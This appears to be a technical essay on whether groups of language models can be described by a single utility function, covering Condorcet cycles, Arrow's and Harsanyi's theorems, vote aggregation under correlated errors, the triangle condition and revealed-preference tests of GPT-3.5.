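Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and economists call the result a Condorcet cycle.

The ordering A, B, C predicts the first two choices correctly and the third wrongly. No ordering can match every choice in a cycle, so the highest possible accuracy is 67 per cent. Each outcome wins one comparison and loses one, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. But the group gives the same answer every time, so its average confidence is 100 per cent.

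The members' separate votes are easier to explain than the group's decisions. In the votes on each pair, 67 per cent favour A over B, 67 per cent favour B over C and 33 per cent favour A over C. A mixture of three orderings reproduces these shares exactly. Under majority rule, the group always chooses A over B and B over C but never A over C, and no mixture of orderings can produce that pattern.

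A cycle also makes the final choice depend on the order of the votes. If the group first decides between A and B and then compares the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A. A system that narrows down a list of options through successive votes could therefore reach different answers from the same members with the same preferences.

Cycles are fairly rare among three outcomes, even when the members' rankings are random. Each member can have any of six rankings, so three members have 216 combinations. Twelve of these produce a cycle: six ways of assigning the three rankings above, and six for the cycle in the other direction. That is 5.6 per cent. The figure is 6.9 per cent with five members and 7.8 per cent with nine, and for very large groups it approaches

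1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3)

or about 8.8 per cent, well below the 25 per cent for a respondent that tosses a coin for each pair.

A long list of outcomes contains so many triples that a cycle is almost inevitable. This matters because developers often train a model on a single score fitted to many people's choices. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that one score can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also show that when at least three people rank the options at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. This holds when all rankings are equally likely and in a family of models where some rankings are more likely than others.

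If a group's choices contain even one cycle, no ordering can match all of them, but one cycle hardly affects held-out accuracy. If three members ranked 500 outcomes at random, the majority's choices would form cycles in about 1.15 million of the 20.7 million triples. Ordering the outcomes by their average position in the three rankings would still predict about 84 per cent of the majority's choices.

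Models with similar preferences should produce fewer cyclic triples than this, because three outcomes cannot form a cycle if all members rank two of them the same way. If everyone prefers x to y, a cycle would require one majority to prefer y to z and another to prefer z to x. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to rank y above z and z above x, and therefore y above x, which contradicts the unanimous preference for x over y.

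Some sets of rankings are worse than random ones. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. Adding two voters can make x beat y without affecting any other pair. One ranks x first, y second and the other outcomes below them in some order. The other ranks those other outcomes first, in reverse order, then x, then y. Their votes cancel out on every pair except x and y. Repeating this for each pair builds the whole pattern with n(n − 1) voters for n outcomes.

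Later constructions need fewer voters, but a small group still cannot produce every pattern of pairwise choices. With 500 outcomes, there are more such patterns than combinations of five members' rankings, and the same count shows that a group would need at least 34 members to produce them all. So although McGarvey's theorem shows that a large enough electorate of consistent members can produce any pattern, a panel of five consistent models cannot.

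Even when members have unequal votes, the group's choices can form any pattern if each member has little power, measured by how often its vote can decide the result. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) showed this by extending McGarvey's theorem to many other rules that treat all outcomes alike and never count extra support against an outcome.

### Preferences along a single dimension

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces an ordering, without cycles, when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the outcomes can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction.

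The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with the three bears. Papa bear prefers hot porridge to warm and warm to cold, Mama bear has the opposite ranking, and Baby bear prefers warm to hot and hot to cold. Warm beats both alternatives by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so the group's ordering is warm, hot, cold. The winner is always the favourite of the median voter, here Baby bear.

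Members only have to agree on which dimension matters, and can disagree about which outcome is best. Such agreement is plausible when the outcomes are different levels of a carbon tax, but much less plausible when they include kayaks, asteroid strikes and property rights for AIs. The group's choices could therefore form an ordering over one set of outcomes and a cycle over another, even with the same members and rule.

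Discussion before a vote may also help. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern, even if they still disagree about the best option.

With an even number of voters, ties can prevent the group's choices from forming one ordering. Suppose one voter ranks C, A, B and the other ranks B, C, A. Their preferences are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. But A ties with B, and B ties with C, while both voters prefer C to A. An ordering that treated ties as indifference would have to rank A and C equally.

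### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule than majority voting could always turn the members' rankings into a group ordering. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do so while meeting a short list of conditions. In their modern form, they are:

1. The rule works for any rankings that the members might have.
2. It always produces an ordering, possibly with ties.
3. If every member prefers x to y, the group does too.
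4. No member is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the group always shares.
5. The group's preference between x and y depends only on how the members rank x against y, and not on where they rank other outcomes. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If there are more than two outcomes, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second.

A pairwise-choice experiment can meet the fifth condition by design. If members have fixed rankings and see and vote on only two outcomes at a time, no other outcome can affect the result. Any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must then fail to produce an ordering for some combination of rankings. The theorem doesn't show that a particular group has such rankings. A group of five models might make choices that form an ordering, then start producing cycles when a developer replaces one of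 the models or changes its instructions.

The table applies four rules to the three members from the first example. The points rule gives an outcome two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third.

| Decision rule | A or B | B or C | A or C | Group's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | B | C | Cycle |
| Orchestrator that follows member 1 | A | B | A | A, B, C |
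| Ranking points | Tie | Tie | Tie | All equal |
| Unanimity | No decision | No decision | No decision | None |

### Orchestrators and dictators

An orchestrator that ignores the other agents is a dictator in Arrow's sense, so the group's choices follow its preferences. The group is coherent if the orchestrator is, however much the workers disagree, and adding coherent workers doesn't remove any cycles the orchestrator produces.

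A member whose preferences always match the group's doesn't necessarily control the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. He always has one ally, so he wins every vote. By Arrow's definition he is a dictator, although he only follows others. A language model that tends to agree with its peers could look like the leader of a group for the same reason. To tell whether the model leads or follows, a researcher would have to change its preferences and see whether the group's choices change.

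### Adding up scores

The points rule in the table is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. It always gives an ordering for a fixed set of outcomes, because each outcome gets a total and totals cannot form a cycle. However, the ordering can depend on which outcomes are in the set, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. In their example, two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Without green, blue beats red by three points to two, so adding a colour that nobody ranks first reverses the order of the other two.

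The fitted ranking also depends on how a researcher records the data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to many people's pooled comparisons gives the same ranking as the Borda count. If a researcher pooled the five members' separate answers about every pair, the fitted utilities would put red above blue. If the researcher recorded majority decisions instead, blue would come first, because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Only the utilities fitted to majority decisions describe what the group chooses when it votes.

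A group can avoid this dependence by scoring each outcome separately. Suppose every member rates each outcome from 0 to 100 without seeing the alternatives, and the group chooses the outcome with the higher total. Its choices cannot form a cycle, and adding another outcome doesn't change the existing totals. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because ratings contain more information than rankings.

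The ratings have to mean roughly the same thing for every member, though. If one model uses the whole scale and another rates everything between 60 and 70, the first will dominate the total. Taking the median rating limits the influence of extreme raters but still assumes a common scale. Letting members divide ten points between the two outcomes in each pair instead can produce cycles, because if each member gives all ten points to its favourite, the rule becomes a majority vote.

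### Unanimity and incomplete preferences

Another response to Arrow's theorem is to weaken the second condition, so that the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that some set of members then decides whenever they all agree, and each of them can veto any group preference that goes against its own. If the set includes everyone, the rule is unanimity.

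A group that requires unanimity never produces cycles, because all its members share every preference it has. When they disagree, the group has no preference. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once argued that this was a stable way for a group to behave. If it keeps whatever it has until everyone wants to switch, nobody can lead it around a cycle and take its money. On that view, a system could avoid exploitation without having a utility function.

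Wentworth withdrew the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, which uses two people choosing a pizza as its example. They agree about the best and worst toppings but not about the order of the other three:

| Place in ranking | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sausage | Sausage |
| Second | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Third | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Fourth | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Last | Cheese | Cheese |

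John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function describes these choices. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other, yet both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

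They can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John agrees to allow moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow moves from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can make each promise take effect only with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. If both promises take effect, the pair has a complete ordering: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

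The argument shows that the members have a reason to complete the group's preferences, but they may not do it. They need a way to make binding promises, and their bargaining has to succeed. They also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Otherwise there may be no probabilities that both members accept, although bets between them might solve this. In a group of language models, a developer usually fixes the decision rule, so the members may have no way to make such a contract. Unanimity is less stable than Wentworth first thought, but a group's preferences could still stay incomplete indefinitely.

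A forced-choice experiment can hide those gaps. Suppose a group picks the first option whenever its members disagree. It will answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first, so averaging over the two orders will record an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as indifference in a single model, but here each member may have a firm preference. Slightly improving one outcome would help distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent respondent should then choose that outcome, while the members of a divided group would usually still disagree.

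The fitted model may not reveal the gaps either. With averaging, the pizza group would choose pepperoni over mushroom every time and split evenly between anchovy and each of the other two. A Thurstonian model can fit these choices almost exactly by giving anchovy a very large variance, but that variance would represent disagreement between two people, not inconsistency in either person's choices.

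### Deriving a utility function from the decision rule

So far, the question has been whether a group's choices fit some utility function. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, start instead with the members' utility functions and the decision rule, and calculate the group's utility function from them. They study organisations that approve or reject one project at a time:

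1. A member whose utility for a project is u approves it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The randomness represents errors of judgement.
2. The decision rule combines the members' probabilities. If two members must both approve, the group's probability is the product of theirs.
3. The group's utility is the number that would give a single decision-maker the same probability of approving.

Suppose two members each have a utility of 0 for a project, so each approves it half the time. If both must approve, the group approves it 25 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a utility of −1.10. If one member's approval is enough, the group approves it 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a utility of 1.10. The same two members therefore form a group that usually rejects the project under the first rule and usually approves it under the second.

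For members with utilities uA and uB, the general formula under unanimity is

U = −ln(e^(−uA) + e^(−uB) + e^(−uA−uB))

When both members must approve, the group's utility is close to the lowest of uA, uB and uA + uB, where uA and uB are the members' utilities. If those are 9 and 7, for example, the group's is 6.87. When one approval is enough, the group's utility is close to the highest of the three. Neither rule gives the average of the members' utilities, which earlier marketing research assumed for families and committees.

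A group's choices can also show a preference that none of its members has. Csaszar and Eklund imagine a university department in which one faction likes theoretical candidates and the other likes empirical ones. If both must approve, the department behaves as if it preferred candidates in the middle, though neither faction does. It also hires rarely, because it approves even its most appealing candidate only about 20 per cent of the time.

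These results don't show that such organisations are coherent, because the method would find a utility function for almost any behaviour. Any approval probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some utility, and the groups here cannot produce a cycle because they judge projects one at a time and never compare two. Csaszar and Eklund argue that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because they describe actual rules and don't look for an ideal one, but actual rules can still produce cycles, as the majority vote shows. They leave majority voting to future work.

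Their conclusions about risk assume that the organisation evaluates gambles with its derived utility function. They consider two members with utilities of 5 + x and −5 + 3x for a project that earns x, and a gamble that gains or loses 10 with equal probability. They calculate that the group values the gamble like a certain loss of 2.5 under unanimity, and like a certain gain of 4.4 when one approval is enough. If the members instead vote on the gamble itself, each values it like a project certain to earn nothing, because their own utilities are linear in x. The group then treats it that way under either rule. A utility function that describes a group's decisions about certain outcomes may therefore fail to predict its decisions about risky ones.

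### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what a group's utility function must look like if the group does handle risk coherently. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility and that the group does too. He also assumed a Pareto condition: if all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

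U(x) = w1 · u1(x) + w2 · u2(x) + … + wn · un(x) + c

A coin toss shows why other formulas fail. Suppose outcome x gives member 1 a utility of 1 and member 2 a utility of 0, outcome y does the reverse, and outcome z gives both 0.5. Tossing a coin between x and y gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and z, and the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent too. But if the group's utility were the lower of its members' utilities, x and y would each have a utility of 0, so the toss would have an expected utility of 0. The group would prefer z, with a utility of 0.5, although neither member does. A weighted sum avoids this because averaging over the coin toss and adding up the members' weighted utilities give the same result in either order.

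The theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count, because the unit of each member's utility is arbitrary. Doubling one member's numbers halves the weight needed for the same result. Critics also question whether a group should maximise expected utility. With equal weights, the group in the example must be indifferent between x, y and the coin toss. A group that preferred the toss because it gave both members a fair chance would violate Harsanyi's assumptions, but few people would call that preference irrational.

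Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a group is considering a plan whose outcome depends on an uncertain event. If the event happens, member 1 gains 1 unit of utility and member 2 loses 2. If it doesn't happen, member 1 loses 2 and member 2 gains 1. Member 1 thinks the event has a 90 per cent chance, and member 2 thinks 10 per cent. Each expects to gain 0.7, so both support the plan. But their gains and losses add up to −1 whether or not the event happens, so a group that gives the members equal weight must reject the plan whatever probability it uses.

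Unequal weights could make this plan acceptable, but the same conflict would arise with other plans. When the members' beliefs and utilities both differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one member's beliefs and utilities.

Rejecting the plan may still be sensible, because both members support it only while they disagree about how likely the event is. Member 1 benefits on average if the probability is above two thirds, and member 2 benefits on average if it is below one third. If they shared their evidence and agreed on one probability, at least one would stop supporting the plan.

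A vote between these two members would approve the plan, while an orchestrator that averaged their probabilities and added their utilities would reject it. The vote respects their unanimous preference but doesn't maximise expected utility, whereas the orchestrator maximises expected utility but overrides that preference. A group of coherent members is therefore not guaranteed to be coherent, because its coherence depends on the decision rule as well as the members.

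## How a group can fit well without being one agent

A group's choices can form a consistent ordering even if the group isn't a single agent. Voting cancels out random variation in the members' answers. A group that lets a different member decide each time can look like one chooser whose preferences vary. Members trained on similar data may also agree before they join the group. The group's choices alone can't rule out these explanations, but researchers can test each one with one further kind of observation.

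### Counting votes

Suppose every member is a copy of one model, and each copy chooses x over y with probability 0.6. The copies vote independently, and the group takes the majority. For an odd number n of copies, the group's probability of choosing x is

Σ C(n, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(n−k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of n. The result is 0.75 for 11 copies and 0.98 for 101.

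This is the arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are two options, the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. A question about preferences has no right answer, but the same arithmetic applies if we replace "the right answer" with "the outcome that the copies lean towards".

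Voting also removes cycles. Suppose a copy chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6 and A over C with probability 0.7. If a researcher asks it about each pair once, its answers form a cycle 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 for one direction plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 for the other). With 101 copies voting on each pair, the rate falls to about 0.04 per cent. The last column of the table gives the results for copies that instead choose C over A with probability 0.6.

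| Copies voting | Probability of choosing x over y | Cycles when copies lean towards A over C | Cycles when copies lean towards C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 22% | 28% |
| 11 | 0.75 | 10% | 44% |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 94% |

Voting amplifies the copies' leaning on each pair of options. The group therefore looks more coherent than its members if those leanings form an ordering, but less coherent if they form a cycle.

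In the favourable case, the group does better than a single copy on all the usual checks. Suppose a researcher knows the copies' true ranking and asks about each pair 20 times. For pairs as close as x and y, the more frequent answer would match the ranking about 81 per cent of the time for a single copy (counting ties as half) and almost every time for the group of 101. If the variances are held fixed, a Thurstonian model would also place x and y about eight times as far apart for the group as for the copy.

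The copies can do all this without exchanging messages or knowing that the others exist. Asking one copy 101 times and tallying the answers would give the same result. Mazeika and colleagues do something similar when they pool 20 answers per pair, so comparing a group's majority decisions with single answers from one member would be misleading.

### When members share their errors

Voting cancels only the variation that is independent between members. Suppose each copy has a position bias. It still chooses x 60 per cent of the time on average, but 80 per cent when x is listed first and 40 per cent when x is listed second. If all 101 copies see the options in the same order, the majority chooses x almost every time when x comes first but only 2 per cent of the time when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, the group chooses x 51 per cent of the time, so a modest preference looks like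 a tie. Shuffling the options separately for each copy would make the votes independent again and bring the figure back to 98 per cent.

Real copies may also have little random variation for a vote to cancel. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They modelled each vote as depending on a hidden score and estimated how strongly different voters' scores were correlated across questions. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples hardly reduced the loss from errors. Although the samples were drawn independently, the model tended to give the same answer to a given question each time, right or wrong. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90 per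 cent suggests that its preferences also have little random variation, except between closely matched outcomes.

Different models share fewer errors, but still many. In Li and Hai's simplest model, every member is right with probability p and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve from the Thurstonian model and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, even an unlimited number of them would be wrong 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one model alone.

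Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families, classifying how pairs of sentences relate, had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18. Adding more such judges could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6, a limit that *Odds Law* (2026) also derives. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Nine judges were worth only 2.0 on a task that asked which of two responses was better.

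A researcher can measure how much of a group's fit comes from counting votes by fitting each member separately and using the members' choice probabilities to predict the group's. If 11 copies each choose x 60 per cent of the time and the group chooses it 75 per cent of the time, majority voting explains the whole improvement. Independent voting could not explain the group choosing x 95 per cent of the time, still less reliably choosing y. The members' interaction would then have to be responsible, but perhaps only because one outcome is easier to argue for.

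### One variable chooser or many fixed ones

A Thurstonian model describes a chooser whose utilities change from one choice to the next, but it can equally well describe a group whose members each have a fixed ranking of the outcomes. We can create each member's ranking by drawing a utility for every outcome from its fitted distribution and sorting the outcomes by utility. A randomly drawn member then decides each question. With enough members, this group chooses x over y as often as the original respondent did.

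For decades, economists have interpreted random utility models as describing either one agent or a population. According to Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, the economists Block and Marschak meant their 1960 model to describe one agent who faces the same choice repeatedly. Daniel McFadden reinterpreted it as a description of a population with varying tastes. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) called the two interpretations "formally equivalent" because the data are the same whether one subject draws a new utility function for each choice or the experimenter draws a new subject, with a fixed utility function, each time. He preferred the population interpretation because it keeps the traditional economic assumption that each individual is consistent.

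The equivalence also holds for distributions other than the normal. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing that random utility models and mixtures of rankings allow exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities. So choices that fit any random utility model well could also come from a population of fixed choosers under the random-member rule.

Developers who fit a single reward score to many people's comparisons use the population version. Cai and Zheng (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that these developers assume the pooled preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Cai and Zheng themselves define a population's preference for one response over another as the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers it, which is the random-member rule in another setting. Even if a reward score predicted the pooled comparisons well, nobody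 would conclude that the people who made them were one agent.

A group can fit well even if its members aren't similar. Suppose seven members of a group of ten rank 500 outcomes in one order and the other three rank them in reverse, so the two camps disagree on every pair. Under the random-member rule, the group follows the majority's ranking 70 per cent of the time on each pair. If the group were asked about each pair 20 times, that ranking would match its more frequent answer on about 97 per cent of pairs, which is better than the accuracy Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

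A goodness-of-fit test could detect a misfit here, because the choice probability is 0.7 both for neighbours in the ranking and for outcomes at opposite ends of it. Under a Thurstonian model, the probability should be further from 0.5 for outcomes at opposite ends. But other populations would pass the test, including the crowd built from a Thurstonian model's own draws.

Economists once made a similar simplification deliberately. McFadden (2000) recalls in *Economic Choices* that before the 1960s they usually treated a whole market as one representative agent and attributed any deviation to measurement error, not to differences within or between people.

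### The triangle condition

The choices of a group under the random-member rule do have to satisfy one constraint. Take any three outcomes and add up the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. If a member has a fixed ranking, each probability is 1 or 0:

| Member's ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
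| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No ranking gives a sum of 0 or 3, because that would require a cycle. The group's probabilities are averages over its members, so their sum must lie between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle condition. Hess and colleagues note that, for up to five outcomes, choice probabilities can come from a population of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies it. With more outcomes, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

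The first three rows of the table are the rankings in Condorcet's paradox. Under the random-member rule, these members give each of the three choices a probability of 2/3, so the sum is 2, the highest that any population can reach. Their majority votes form a cycle with a sum of 3, so no mixture of rankings can reproduce it.

Condorcet's three-member example also shows that the random-member rule does not guarantee a good fit. If a researcher asks the group about each pair once, the answers form a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if a coin toss decided each answer. Whether a single ordering fits well depends on how the members' rankings are distributed. It does fit well when one camp is clearly larger, for example.

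A majority vote can violate the condition even when every member satisfies it. In the last column of the voting table, each copy's three probabilities are 0.6, so they add up to 1.8. When 101 copies vote, the group's three probabilities add up to 2.94. A violation therefore rules out the random-member rule with members who choose from rankings, but it doesn't show that the group is more unified than a group that follows that rule with such members.

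Passing is weak evidence, because a respondent that tosses a coin also passes, with a sum of 1.5. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applied the condition to 20 language models' choices between gambles, in 30 combinations of gamble set and question format. On average, the models passed in 25.2 combinations at the lowest temperature and 28.1 at the highest. The researchers attribute the rise to choice probabilities moving towards one half, not to more coherent preferences. Models not trained to follow instructions also passed more often than those that were, but they did worse on weak stochastic transitivity.

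**Repeated choices by identified members** can distinguish a group whose members have different fixed preferences from one whose members each vary in what they choose. Both groups can have the same overall choice probabilities, but they differ in how often a member repeats its answer. Suppose 70 per cent of a group's members prefer x and 30 per cent prefer y, and each mistakenly chooses the other option 10 per cent of the time. Under the random-member rule, the group chooses x 66 per cent of the time. If the researcher asks the same member twice, the two answers match 82 per cent of the time. If every member instead chose x with probability 0.66 each time, the answers would match only 55 per cent of the time.

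The calculation also works in reverse. A match rate of 82 per cent implies an error rate of 10 per cent, assuming members choose the option they prefer more often than not. If 66 per cent of all choices are x, that error rate implies that 70 per cent of the members prefer x. Psychologists call this a true-and-error model. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* uses one to separate people's lasting preferences from slips such as misreading a description or pressing the wrong button. The method assumes errors are independent and preferences don't change between the first and second time a question is asked.

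With language models, the researcher should repeat the question in a fresh conversation. When the benchmark of gambles included a record of each model's ten most recent choices, the average number of combinations that passed the triangle condition fell from 26.4 to 16.7 for the 12 models tested. Members that can see the group's earlier answers may likewise be reacting to those answers as well as to the outcomes.

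The researcher also needs to know which member decided each question. A developer can usually log this, but someone who sees only the group's final answers can't tell. If one member's answers, when it is asked alone, vary as much as the whole group's, the variation lies within the members, and this test would not explain it.

### Members who already agree

If the members of a group rank the options the same way, a utility function will fit the group's choices well under almost any decision rule. If they all prefer x to y, a majority vote, a random member and an orchestrator chosen from among them will all choose x. The good fit doesn't show how the group makes decisions, because the rule affects its choices only when members disagree.

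Models in a group are likely to agree to some extent, since more capable models have more similar utilities. Shared mistakes are further evidence of a common background, whereas models could give the same right answers simply because each is accurate. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60 per cent of the time on some benchmarks.

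Shared biases, which make a panel of judges less accurate, can also make a group's preferences look more coherent. If five models all favour outcomes with longer descriptions, their votes will follow a consistent ordering by length. Checking judges' answers against an answer key reveals a shared bias as lower accuracy, but preferences have no answer key, so the bias would only improve the utility function's fit.

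A group can also appear to agree because the questions are undemanding. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) studied 26 months of grocery purchases by 480 American households. For a typical pair of households, the probability that a single utility function could explain both households' purchases was 0.99. Seror then repeatedly sampled every household's purchases and sorted the households into groups, so that one utility function could explain all the purchases within a group. On average, two households ended up in the same group only 37 per cent of the time.

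The second figure is lower partly because a conflict with any third household can keep two compatible households apart, so it doesn't mean that 63 per cent of pairs have conflicting tastes. It does show that pairs can be almost perfectly compatible even when no single utility function describes the whole population. In a second data set, of people choosing between lotteries, the gap between the two measures grew from 0.38 with one choice per person to 0.94 with ten, because the additional choices revealed differences that already existed.

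A researcher studying a group of language models can start by reporting the fitted utility function's accuracy separately for the pairs on which the members disagree. If the group settled those pairs by tossing a coin, accuracy on them would be about 50 per cent, however high it was overall.

If too few pairs divide the members, the researcher can give them opposed preferences, for example by instructing each to follow a different ranking. In a group of three, Condorcet's three rankings work better than reversing one member's ranking, which leaves the other two in agreement, so a majority vote would still produce a perfect ordering. With Condorcet's rankings, a majority vote should produce a cycle, while the random-member rule should give probabilities of 2/3.

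A researcher would first have to check that each member follows its assigned ranking when asked alone, since a model may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its training. If the group still chose according to one ordering, prior agreement among the members could not be the reason, but one member might be overruling the others.

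## Economic tests that separate one chooser from several

Economists face a similar problem with households. A survey records what a couple bought but not which partner wanted it, so anyone predicting their spending has to decide whether to treat them as one chooser. Many of the tests use choices from budgets, in which the respondent spends a fixed amount on several goods at prices that change between questions.

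### Budgets and revealed preference

A bundle is a list of quantities, such as two apples and four pears. A respondent that buys bundle x when it could have afforded y reveals a preference for x over y. If it also reveals a preference for y over z, it indirectly reveals one for x over z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that a respondent that has directly or indirectly revealed a preference for x over y never buys y when x would have cost less.

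Suppose a respondent has $10 to spend in each of two questions:

| Question | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| Second | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

Each time, the respondent could have bought the other bundle and kept $2. The two purchases therefore reveal opposite preferences, which violates GARP.

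In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if a continuous, increasing and concave utility function can explain all of them. Such a function exists exactly when there are numbers u and λ that satisfy, for every pair of questions s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · (cost of bundle s at the prices in t − amount spent in t)

Here u_s is the utility of the bundle bought in question s, and λ_t, which must be positive, is the value of an extra dollar in question t. In the example, the first question requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and the second requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

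Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if choices pass GARP, no further test of the same data can reject utility maximisation. The GARP test also needs no assumption about how utilities vary, unlike a Thurstonian fit.

Researchers usually report how close a respondent comes to passing. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), Afriat's index is by far the most widely used measure. It counts a revealed preference only if the rejected bundle cost at most a share e of what the respondent spent. The index is the largest e at which no violations remain. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 80 per cent of the budget each time, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means the choices pass, but Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the respondent spent.

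### What language models have scored

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets. For each budget, the model divided 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, or between a payment to itself and one to a stranger. The researchers repeated each set 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. The table shows the average efficiency index.

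| Type of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on the standard version. Its scores fell sharply when the researchers expressed prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. Its scores also fell when it had to pick one of eleven listed divisions. People's scores fell less.

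The high scores may come from a single rule for dividing points, whatever the points buy, rather than from preferences about the goods. Such a rule would satisfy GARP. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices and found that GPT-3.5's weight on the first good stayed between 0.50 and 0.51 across all four types of choice, and its sensitivity to prices barely changed. It divided points between meat and tomatoes much as it did between itself and a stranger. People, by contrast, gave their own payment a weight of 0.74 against the stranger's.

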